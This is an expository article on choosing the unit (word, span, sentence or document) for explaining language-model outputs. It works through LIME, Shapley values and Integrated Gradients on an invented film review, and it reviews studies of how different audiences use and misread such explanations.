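# Word, sentence or document: choosing the level at which to explain a language model's output

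## What the levels are and who asks for explanations

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Some language models are classifiers, which sort texts into categories, such as positive or negative film reviews, or spam and legitimate email. Generative models write text, such as a summary or an answer to a question. Both kinds turn their input into numbers and process them using millions or billions of learned weights, and nobody can tell the reason for an output just by looking at the weights. The field of explainable natural language processing tries to provide such reasons in a form people can use.

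Many explanations of a language model's output point to part of a text, such as particular words, a sentence or a document. The size of that part matters, and so does who the explanation is for. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) borrow a description of explanation as a three-part relation, in which someone explains something to someone.

### One review at three levels

Suppose a classifier receives this review, invented for the purpose:

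> The first hour drags. The acting is not bad. I left the cinema happy.

The classifier labels it positive, with a probability of 0.80. (The numbers here are invented too.)

A language model reads text as tokens. Each token is a word or part of a word, so "happy" may be one token and a rare surname may be three. A unit is the stretch of text that receives one score or one citation in an explanation, and the level, or granularity, is the size of that unit. An attribution score measures how much a unit moved the model's output. One way to get the score, called perturbation, is to remove or mask the unit, run the model again and observe how the output changes. If removing "happy" lowers the output's probability from 0.80 to 0.50, that word scores +0.30.

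| Level | Unit removed | Probability of "positive" without it | Attribution score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | drags | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| Word | not | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Word | bad | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Word | happy | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Sentence | The first hour drags. | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| Sentence | The acting is not bad. | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| Sentence | I left the cinema happy. | 0.45 | +0.35 |

A document-level explanation of the same output could be a single line: the review as a whole is positive, 0.80.

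The word-level version shows "not" as strong praise and "bad" as weak criticism. A person wouldn't read either word that way, so the reader has to recombine them into "not bad". The sentence-level version correctly counts the mild praise for the acting as mildly favourable, but it doesn't show whether the model handled the negation or merely reacted to the word "acting". The single document score shows neither how the sentence counted nor how the model handled the negation, though it may still be enough for someone sorting ten thousand reviews.

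The scores for "not" and "bad" add up to +0.21, but their sentence scores +0.08. The scores differ because deleting "not" leaves "The acting is bad", which reverses the meaning, while deleting the whole sentence only removes the remark. With plain deletion, a reader can't get the sentence scores by adding up the word scores.

A unit can also combine separate pieces of text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the ordinary word-level explanation as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each of the n input tokens, and also describes explanations that score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans. Her example is a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. A link between "the most populous county in the USA" in one text and "Los Angeles County" in the other shows that the model connected the two phrases, whereas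 highlighting "California" and "USA" separately doesn't show any connection.

The task often determines the level. Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, most of them written or marked by people, and found that most researchers who collected highlights let annotators freely mark words, phrases or sentences. Others fixed the unit as words for judging style, phrases for hate speech, sentences for checking claims against a source, and paragraphs for predicting alleged legal violations in court cases.

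### Choices that look like a choice of level

The table varies the size of the input unit and holds everything else still. People often mix up that choice with two others.

"Level" can refer to the size of the output being explained. A sentiment classifier produces one label, so there is rarely a choice to make. A generative model that summarises ten reviews might write eighty words, and a reader could ask why it chose a particular word, wrote a particular sentence, or gave that answer as a whole. The size of the output can vary independently of the size of the units used to explain it. For example, word scores can explain an entire answer, and a whole document can be the reason given for one sentence. Sun notes that researchers have only recently adapted attribution methods to outputs of many tokens. Explanations of longer outputs are also harder to test. *Counterfactual Simulatability of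 LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) describes a news summariser that explains its output by saying a summary should include the key event. Someone who then sees an article on the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics can infer that the summary will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

The other is whether the explanation concerns one output or the model's behaviour in general. A local explanation covers one output. Every score in the table is local. "Bad" counts for −0.04 in this review and might count for −0.40 in one that says plainly that the acting is bad. The claim that "bad" lowers the score in most reviews is about the model in general, even though it mentions a single word. The same person may want both kinds of explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor using a program that estimates patients' risk. The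 doctor wants an overview of the system when first learning to use it, and the reasons for one patient's score when treating that patient.

"Document-level" causes trouble of its own, because people use the term for three different things:

- One score for a whole text, as with the 0.80 above. It reports the model's verdict and leaves the reasons inside the text unmarked.
- A training document or similar case offered as the reason. The explanation of the film review might be four earlier reviews that the model treats as alike, and the reader has to work out what they share.
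- A source document cited for an answer. A generative model writes that a film lasts two hours and links to a page about the film.

Similar cases and citations need different checks. For a similar case, the reader needs to know whether the model treats the two texts alike, or whether training on the older text influenced the output. The first check on a citation is whether the page supports the sentence, which it may do even if the model never used the page. If the citation is only a link, the reader also has to find the passage. Wiegreffe and Marasović excluded from their review any dataset that gave a document as evidence without locating the relevant passage.

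### Five audiences and what each has to do

A lay user, who has no training in machine learning or the subject of the text, has to decide whether to accept the output. A domain expert, such as a physician or a lawyer, has to weigh the output against their own reading of the same text and answer for the decision. A developer has to find out why the model fails and change it. An auditor has to judge from outside whether the system meets a rule or standard and record the finding. An affected person, who is subject to a decision someone else makes with the model's help, has to understand that decision well enough to accept or contest it, often without having seen the system.

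Some schemes combine these groups. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes an insurance company that uses a program to decide whom to insure and at what price, and groups the staff who operate it, the company's director and the clients as one community of "users". That seems too coarse here, because the staff can override the program's advice, while the clients can only accept the result or complain. Later schemes tend to separate them. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, distinguishes the human operator who validates outputs from the people affected by them, and *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) adopts a division into developers, users, deployers and affected parties.

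Even five groups are a simplification. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects to sorting people into machine-learning experts and everyone else, and instead describes them by what they know and the context in which they know it. A physician who has worked with computer-aided diagnosis for years, for example, has learned a lot about the mistakes such programs make.

The groups also want conflicting things. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors need a degree of formality that may clash with the simplicity end users look for and the efficiency developers want. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and academic researchers and found no shared definition of an explanation. The interviewees mainly wanted faithfulness and simplicity, and 73% of them had low satisfaction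 with the methods they used. The sample is small, but the interviewees work with explanations professionally.

Researchers have studied some audiences much more than others. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that work on trust in AI mostly ignores people who are affected by a system without using it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people act on AI advice, and 20 of them had novices as participants.

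### What counts as a good explanation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers use proxies. A highlight is sufficient if the marked words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensive if the prediction no longer follows without them. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer won't waste any more words on it. Marking only the insult isn't comprehensive, because the remark about wasting words still signals a negative review. Sun acknowledges that the deletions in these tests can produce input unlike anything the model normally sees, so a change in output may partly reflect the damage to the text. For example, a deletion could leave the sentence "The acting is not."

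Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Highlighting "happy" is a plausible explanation of the film review's label whether or not the model used the word.

Simulatability is how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's output. Suppose a model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has taught the reader something false about the model, however correct the answer about dolphins was. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model doing the predicting. The usual measurement has two phases, prediction without the explanation and then with it:

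gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this gain to compare levels. They took three question-answering models and 1,204 pairs of questions, and had another language model predict the answer to the second question in each pair. The two questions in each pair were about the same passage. Telling the predictor which sentence had mattered most for the first answer raised its exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. Telling it which word had mattered most raised or lowered accuracy by about one point at most. No people took part, so the result doesn't show how explanations affect human readers.

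A gain in accuracy can come from information that isn't specific to the model being explained. Hong and Roth also gave the predictor a model's step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy by 24 points for one of the three models. The same reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points on average when the predictor had to guess the *other* models' answers, so much of the help came from information about the passage and the questions.

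Task accuracy is the share of decisions a person gets right with the model's help, and time is how long they take. Simulatability is a poor substitute for either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and the output of a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One experiment tested simulatability by asking participants to predict the AI's answer about fat content, and another asked for their own answer. Results from the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task. They attribute this to the prediction task forcing people to study the AI, whereas people making a decision can ignore it.

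Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, experimenters usually have participants answer alone, see the advice and answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter:

| First answer and advice | Participant switches to the advice | Participant keeps the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
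| Answer wrong, advice right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Answer right, advice wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The ratio for each row is the number of correct outcomes divided by all outcomes in that row, and ideally both ratios would be 1. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies a closely related pair of ratios to advice from language models. High accuracy can hide a low ratio. For example, a participant who accepts everything from a model that is right 90 times in 100 will be 90% accurate, but will have a ratio of 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row.

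Definitions vary between studies, though. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines "over-trust" as the share of all wrong advice that participants followed, regardless of their initial answers. Two experiments can therefore report similar-sounding figures that measure different things.

### Why ratings measure something else

Many studies ask people which explanation they prefer, or how much they trust the system. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may trust a system too much because it agrees with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway.

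*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used participants' ratings to compare highlighted words with explanations written by a language model, for a system that identifies fake reviews. Participants favoured the written explanations on all six qualities they rated, including satisfaction and understandability. These ratings are useful to anyone designing the display, but they don't show whether a reader with the written explanation would catch more fake reviews.

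In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits with the help of an AI agent. A third got useful explanations, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, and the rest got none. On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet people who got empty explanations were as satisfied with the agent as those who got useful ones.

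People can even prefer the explanation that helps them less. Wang and colleagues gave 204 participants a language model's reasoning either as text or as a diagram with the same content. On verbal puzzles the diagram cut over-trust by 14 percentage points, but people were less satisfied with it. On visual puzzles it made their reliance worse, but they liked it more. The experiment varied the format and not the size of the unit, so it can't show whether words or sentences work better. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar split when participants made their own decisions about the meals. Participants recognised the AI's errors better when it showed similar meals as its reason, but they preferred and trusted the version that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues allow, however, that preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an explanation at all.

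## Scoring single words

The most common way to explain a text classifier's output is to colour individual words, with a stronger colour for a higher score. The word scores in the film review table came from deleting one word at a time, which tests each word only against an otherwise complete text. Two standard alternatives, LIME and Shapley values, delete words in many combinations. Integrated Gradients, another standard method, gradually changes the input from a blank to the full text and tracks how the output responds.

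The phrase "not bad" from the review is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose the model outputs a number that is above zero for favourable text and below zero for unfavourable text. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Words the model receives | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Neither word | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.8 |
| "not bad" | +0.4 |

Deleting one word at a time from the full phrase gives "not" a score of 0.4 − (−0.8) = +1.2 and "bad" a score of 0.4 − (−0.2) = +0.6, so both words appear positive. The scores add up to 1.8, although the whole phrase moves the output by only 0.4.

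### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is to imitate a complicated model's behaviour around one input with a formula simple enough to read. On text it works as follows:

1. Make many versions of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted. Write each version as a list z of ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that is still there and 0 for a deleted word.
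2. Run the model on every version and record its output, f(z).
3. Give each version a weight, π(z), which is higher the closer the version is to the original text.
4. Fit a linear formula, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, by choosing the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The coefficient wᵢ is the score of word i. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of words in the formula, which keeps the explanation to a handful of words. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier that accepts text.

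"Not bad" has four versions. If they all count equally and there is no penalty, the best linear formula is −0.35, plus 0.5 if "not" is present, minus 0.1 if "bad" is present. It predicts +0.05 for the whole phrase, where the model outputs +0.4, and it is off by the same 0.35 on the other three versions. No linear formula can fit all four, because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present.

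The scores also depend on the weights. If each deleted word halves a version's weight, the scores become +0.73 for "not" and +0.13 for "bad". The score for "bad" has changed from slightly negative to slightly positive, although the model is the same. On longer texts, LIME also picks its deletions at random, so two runs can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that fitting LIME's formula involves several sources of uncertainty, and warns users not to overlook them.

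LIME can also be slow. In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne et al., 2019), it took 64 seconds on one processor thread to explain a model's classification of each pair of sentences. Highlights taken from the model's attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each token, took 0.01 seconds but agreed much less with the words that people had marked.

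### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP applies them to models. The words are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in every possible order, and noting how much the output changes as each word arrives. The average change is the word's Shapley value. "Not bad" has two possible orders:

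| Order of arrival | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "bad" arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "not", then "bad" | −0.2 − 0 = −0.2 | 0.4 − (−0.2) = +0.6 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.4 − (−0.8) = +1.2 | −0.8 − 0 = −0.8 |
| Average | **+0.5** | **−0.1** |

For a text of n words, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in the set. The last bracket is the change in output when word i is added to S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i, which is always 1/2 when there are two words.

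Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one, which here is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Scores from deleting one word at a time don't always add up to this difference, and those above missed it by a wide margin.

The drawback is that exact Shapley values require running the model on every subset of the words. The film review has 14 words and therefore 16,384 subsets, while a text of 100 words has about 10³⁰. In practice people use approximations such as Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula to the results, as LIME does. It weights the samples so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. People also have to choose whether to remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a blank "mask" token. Either method can produce text unlike anything the model normally reads.

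### Integrated Gradients

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients relies on the fact that an embedding, unlike a word, can be shrunk partway towards a blank. The method starts from a baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, and moves every embedding in a straight line towards its real value. At each point along the way, it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one of the numbers changed slightly.

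The score of token i is:

IGᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢⱼ ] dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, j indexes the numbers in the token's embedding, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The score is each number's change from baseline to real input times the average gradient between them, summed over the embedding. The tokens' scores also add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of steps.

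To apply this to "not bad", let a and b be the strengths of "not" and "bad", each between 0 and 1. The simplest formula that passes through all four outputs is:

f = −0.2a − 0.8b + 1.4ab

Both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "bad" starts at −0.8, when the text is blank, and ends at +0.6, when "not" is fully present. Its average is −0.1. The gradient for "not" goes from −0.2 to +1.2 and averages +0.5. These averages match the Shapley values, but only because the formula is simple. On a real model the two methods usually differ.

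Integrated Gradients needs far fewer model runs than exact Shapley values, but it requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only send text to a model and read the reply can't use it.

### What the scores for "not bad" leave out

| Method | "not" | "bad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting one word at a time | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| LIME, all versions weighted equally | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| LIME, weight halved for each deleted word | +0.73 | +0.13 |
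| Shapley values | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.5 | −0.1 |

A reader who gets the Shapley values sees "not" in strong green and "bad" in faint red. The display leaves out the most important thing about the phrase, which is that the two words together do something that neither does alone. The size of that interaction is the output for both words, minus the output for each word alone, plus the output for neither:

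0.4 − (−0.2) − (−0.8) + 0 = +1.4

The Shapley calculation gives each word half of the interaction of +1.4. "Not" gets −0.2 + 0.7 = +0.5, and "bad" gets −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1. The interaction is almost three times as large as the largest score displayed.

A cruder model might always add 0.5 for "not" and subtract 0.1 for "bad". It doesn't handle negation, yet its highlights for this phrase would be identical to the original model's. If the reviewer had written just "bad", the crude model would output −0.1 and the original −0.8. A reader who sees only the highlights can't tell which model produced them, and so can't use them to predict how the model would score other text. More accurate Shapley values wouldn't help, because one number per word can't represent how two words interact.

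### What single words show well

Word scores work best when the important fact about a model is that it reacts to a particular word. A classifier for abusive comments might react to the name of an ethnic group wherever it appears, or a spam filter to a particular sender's name. In such cases, a single highlighted word can be enough to alert a reader to the problem.

*A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 92.4% accuracy on test messages. LIME's highlights showed that a quirk of the dataset had made the task much easier, and that the classifier couldn't have told the two kinds of document apart in the real world. This problem was hard to see from the accuracy figure or by reading the messages.

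Each of these explanations covers only one prediction, so judging the model as a whole requires looking at several. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose a small set of predictions that represent the model's behaviour without repeating each other.

Word scores do worse when the output depends on a relationship between words that are far apart. Thorne and colleagues studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of their examples pairs "Children smiling and waving at a camera" with "The kids are frowning". The second sentence contradicts the first because "frowning" clashes with "smiling" and "kids" means the same as "children". Colouring all four words doesn't show which words are related. They ran LIME on each sentence separately, so they never tested the effect of removing words from both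 at once. They concluded that explanations for this task should compare pairs of words.

Their results also give reason for caution about using human highlights as the standard. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of the method's highlighted words that people had also marked with the share of people's marks that the method found. LIME scored 54% on the first sentence of each pair and 62% on the second. A program trained directly on human highlights scored slightly higher, at 56% and 65%, but it tended to mark words that are common in people's highlights, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", whether or not they explained the particular example.

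Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, argue that SHAP and LIME are hard to read because they score tokens one at a time. The important tokens may be scattered across a text, and many small positive scores can outweigh one large negative score without the reader noticing. They instead train a second neural network to hide whatever the classifier doesn't need, and it is built to favor continuous stretches. They tested it on DNA sequences, which models also read as tokens. The classifier identified the broadest category correctly 99% of the time on the full sequence and 98% when tokens could be partly hidden. Accuracy fell to 76% when they rounded each token to either fully visible or fully hidden, the version a person could most easily read. No readers took part, so the study didn't test whether continuous stretches are easier to understand.

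Generative models raise a different question: whether the answer came from the supplied text or from training. Sun tested whether highlights can answer it. In one example, the model has learned that the answer to a question is Havana, but a passage in the prompt gives Accra. If the model answers "Accra", it must have taken the word from the passage, so researchers know the correct highlight in advance, which they almost never do when testing explanations.

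Sun ran this test on five language models with four highlighting methods. Gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, were little help in finding the source of the answer. A method that Sun adapted for the purpose, which reads a signal from one component of the model, usually did best. The passage's position in the prompt biased all four methods. All four also became less accurate as the passage grew longer, which is a serious limitation because people mostly want this kind of help with long documents.

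### Scoring pairs of words and spans

If the missing piece is the interaction, an obvious remedy is to score the interaction itself. The +1.4 for "not bad" is one such score. Another is the bivariate Shapley value, which Sun uses. It takes the Shapley formula for word i but keeps only the sets that already contain word j. For "not", given "bad", that leaves one set:

½ × [0.4 − (−0.8)] = +0.6

For "bad", given "not", the result is ½ × [0.4 − (−0.2)] = +0.3. Averaging the two gives the pair a score of +0.45.

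The two pair scores measure different things. For the crude model that ignores negation, the +1.4 correctly becomes 0 because the words don't interact, but the bivariate score becomes +0.1. The bivariate score measures how much the words contribute when both are present, including what each would have contributed without the other. A highlighted pair is therefore not proof that the model connected the two words.

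Pairs are also numerous. A 10-token claim and a 30-token piece of evidence have 300 pairs between them, many of which make little sense in isolation. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) points out that earlier attempts to group related tokens picked them from arbitrary positions, so the groups didn't necessarily read as phrases. It instead scores links between spans, which are unbroken stretches of text that make sense on their own.

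Sun treats each token as a point in a network and each pair score as the strength of the link between two points. The Louvain algorithm then looks for clusters with strong links inside them and weak links to the rest. Neighbouring tokens in a cluster form a span on each side, and the score of the two linked spans is the average score of the token pairs within them.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares single words, word pairs and span pairs. It uses two small language models, BERT and BART, on natural language inference and fact-checking, and computes scores from Shapley values, attention and gradients, which makes 12 comparisons in all. A span pair contains more words than a single word, so each kind of explanation gets the same number of distinct words. Sun's thesis includes the full results.

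Single words did best on comprehensiveness, which measures whether masking the words changes the prediction. They came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and word pairs came first in the other 5. Span pairs did best on sufficiency, which measures whether the spans preserve the prediction on their own, and also came first in 7 of the 12. Sun's explanation is that spans include words that make a phrase readable but don't affect the prediction. These words waste space when the aim is to remove what matters, but they help when the phrase has to stand on its own.

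Sun and colleagues also measured simulatability, with a second model doing the predicting. Span pairs helped most in the majority of comparisons:

| Explanation | Average gain in F1 | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single words | 3.1 points | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Word pairs | 3.0 points | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Span pairs | 4.8 points | 1.8 | 7.9 |

Spans have a real but fragile advantage over single words. The table covers explanations marked with symbols inside the text. When Sun and colleagues listed the same words after the text instead, the largest gain for single words fell from 8.3 points to 3.4. That 4.9-point difference in presentation is larger than the average gap between words and spans.

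Spans may also match human reasoning less closely than they appear to. On fact-checking with BERT, span pairs scored 67% to 72% for agreement with the words that people had marked, compared with 57% to 61% for single words. But randomly chosen spans scored 67.5% and random words 63%, so much of the apparent advantage comes from picking whole phrases, which people also tend to mark. The evidence is better for the links between spans. On natural language inference, attention-based span pairs scored 57% for agreement with people's own pairings, compared with 34% for random pairs, though the Shapley-based version scored only 30%.

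The explanations were not tested with human readers. Both models are much smaller and older than current generative systems, which Sun and colleagues left out because they require too much computing. The comparison gives a reason to try spans when a task depends on matching two texts, but it doesn't show that people would understand them better.

### How people misread coloured words

Readers still have to interpret word scores, even perfectly accurate ones. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people do this with 50 online workers. Each worker saw 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words coloured in shades of red, supposedly by a model that judges sentiment. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were in fact random, but they were the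 workers' only information about the model, so nothing else about a word should have affected its rating.

Colour had by far the largest effect, but other things mattered too. Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Words in shorter sentences got higher ratings, as did strongly positive or negative words. The last effect suggests that people partly rated how important the word would be to *them*, rather than to the model. One participant gave a full stop a 3 despite its red colour, because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. But a model can rely on punctuation, and a highlight should reveal oddities like this.

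Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking program, and then with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores for English reviews. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but word frequency (how common a word is in the language) did so only in the third, so the bias from word length is much better established.

The distortions are small compared with the effect of colour. In the first study, the F statistic, which measures the strength of evidence for an effect, was 729 for colour, 4.2 for word length and 1.6 for sentiment. People mostly read the display correctly, and their errors matter mainly when two words have similar scores. The influence of word length disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured backgrounds with bar charts.

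Neighbouring words are harder to handle. "York" means something different after "New", and a display that colours the two separately leaves the reader to work out how they combine. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences. It analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw real SHAP scores.

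With random colours, a strongly coloured left neighbour could make the rated word seem more important if the two words formed a phrase. If they didn't, a strongly coloured neighbour on either side made the rated word seem less important by comparison. With SHAP scores, the only clear effect came from the word to the right within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues think this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random colours don't.

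These effects are smaller still. In the random-colour experiment, the F statistics for neighbours ranged from 0 to 1.5, compared with 581 for the word's own colour and 16 for its length. Two of the three significant results only just passed the usual threshold. Both experiments again found an effect of word length, but neither found one of word frequency.

Both papers are a few years old and concern classifiers, but a newer model wouldn't necessarily prevent the misreadings, because most participants saw random colours that no model had produced. A bigger limitation is that participants rated words in isolated sentences and never had to decide whether the model was right. Someone checking a long generated answer might make these mistakes more often, or might ignore the colours.

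Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep showing importance word by word. Their measurements are a fairly weak argument for stopping, since people got most of the information from the colours. The example of "not bad" is a stronger argument, because a reader who interprets the colours of both words as intended still can't tell whether the model understood the phrase.

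## Scoring whole sentences

A single score for the sentence "The acting is not bad" saves the reader from working out how "not" and "bad" combine. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to compute such a score. The indirect method scores every word and adds up the scores within each sentence. The direct method removes the whole sentence at once and measures how the output changes.

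They justify adding word scores only for methods whose scores sum to the model's output, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Scores from deleting one word at a time don't meet this condition. For "not bad", these scores add up to more than four times the effect of the whole phrase.

The direct method works with any technique that removes parts of the text, including LIME and SHAP, by removing whole sentences instead of words. It also makes the calculation much smaller. The film review has 16,384 subsets of words but only 8 of sentences, so exact Shapley values for its sentences take eight runs of the model. Integrated Gradients works on the embedding of each token, so its score for a sentence has to be the sum of the token scores.

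### When the two methods disagree

Suppose a text has a two-word sentence and a one-word sentence, and the model outputs 1 if all three words are present and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Two-word sentence | One-word sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding up the words' Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values for whole sentences | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 1 | 1 |

The three words are equally necessary, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, and the longer sentence, which contains two of them, gets a total of 2/3. If Shapley values are computed for sentences instead of words, the two sentences are equally necessary and each gets 1/2. Removing either sentence alone takes the output from 1 to 0, so scoring by removal gives each sentence a 1.

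All of these results are valid. Adding up the words' Shapley values divides the credit for an interaction equally among the words involved, while computing Shapley values directly for sentences divides it equally among the sentences. The two methods agree if the sentences contribute independently, even when words inside a sentence interact, as "not" and "bad" do. They can differ when one sentence changes the effect of another, as in "What a masterpiece. I fell asleep twice."

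Direct scores also depend on where the sentences end. If a full stop splits the two-word sentence into two, there are three players and each gets 1/3. Punctuation can therefore change the explanation of a text even if the model ignores punctuation.

### How a sentence's length affects its score

Adding up word scores favours long sentences. If each word in a 30-word sentence scores +0.01, the sentence scores +0.30 and outranks "Loved it", whose two words total +0.20. Averaging the word scores favours short sentences instead, giving "Loved it" +0.10 and the long sentence +0.01. With averaging, a sentence with one important word also loses half its score if the writer doubles its length with words that have no effect.

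If each word's score has a random error of similar size, the error in the sum for a 36-word sentence is six times as large as for a single word, and the error in the average is a sixth as large. These errors also make unusually high sums more likely to come from long sentences and unusually high averages more likely to come from short ones.

Researchers working on generative models use both. *TokenShapley* (2025) calculates how much each token of a supplied text contributed to each token of an answer. To get the contribution of a sentence S to an answer A, it adds the scores for every pair:

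φ(S → A) = Σ φ(z → a), over all tokens z in S and all tokens a in A

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average over the same block of pairs. Their method, CAGE, traces how a prompt influences an answer both directly and through the sentences the model writes in between. It sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add to 1. If a 4-token sentence in the prompt averages 0.10 per token and a 40-token sentence averages 0.02, averaging gives the short sentence 83% of the influence. Adding the scores would give it 33%, because the totals are 0.4 and 0.8.

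CAGE averages scores only when the underlying method scores tokens, as Integrated Gradients does. With perturbation, it removes whole sentences, so the paper's results combine two kinds of sentence score. Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with a simpler approach that counts only the prompt's direct influence, and CAGE was more faithful in all 120 comparisons. Both approaches started from the same sentence scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging was the right choice.

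### Removing sentences does less damage to the text

In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), Rychener, Renard and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges every natural sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer if the verb is missing. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" flips its prediction, which makes "was" look important but doesn't help explain how the classifier handles normal text.

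They measured this kind of damage on 10,000 Wikipedia passages using BERT, which condenses each passage into a single embedding that many classifiers use. They removed either a random sentence from each passage or the same number of randomly chosen words. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the new and original embeddings, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The distance was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing a sentence.

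The next test used less drastic deletions. Rychener and colleagues removed either five words or one sentence from passages, then trained a program to tell the altered passages from the originals by their embeddings. Sentences in these passages average about 27 words, so deleting one removed much more text. Yet the program was right 81% of the time for missing words and only 57% for a missing sentence, where guessing would get 50%. With RoBERTa, a similar model, the figures were 86% and 70%, so removing a sentence can still change the embeddings noticeably. The idea that classifiers make more mistakes on the altered passages is reasonable, but neither test checked it.

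The other advantage of sentences is that there are fewer of them. The passages average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, so there are about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ combinations of words but only about 34 of sentences. Twenty runs of the model cover 58% of the sentence combinations and almost none of the word combinations.

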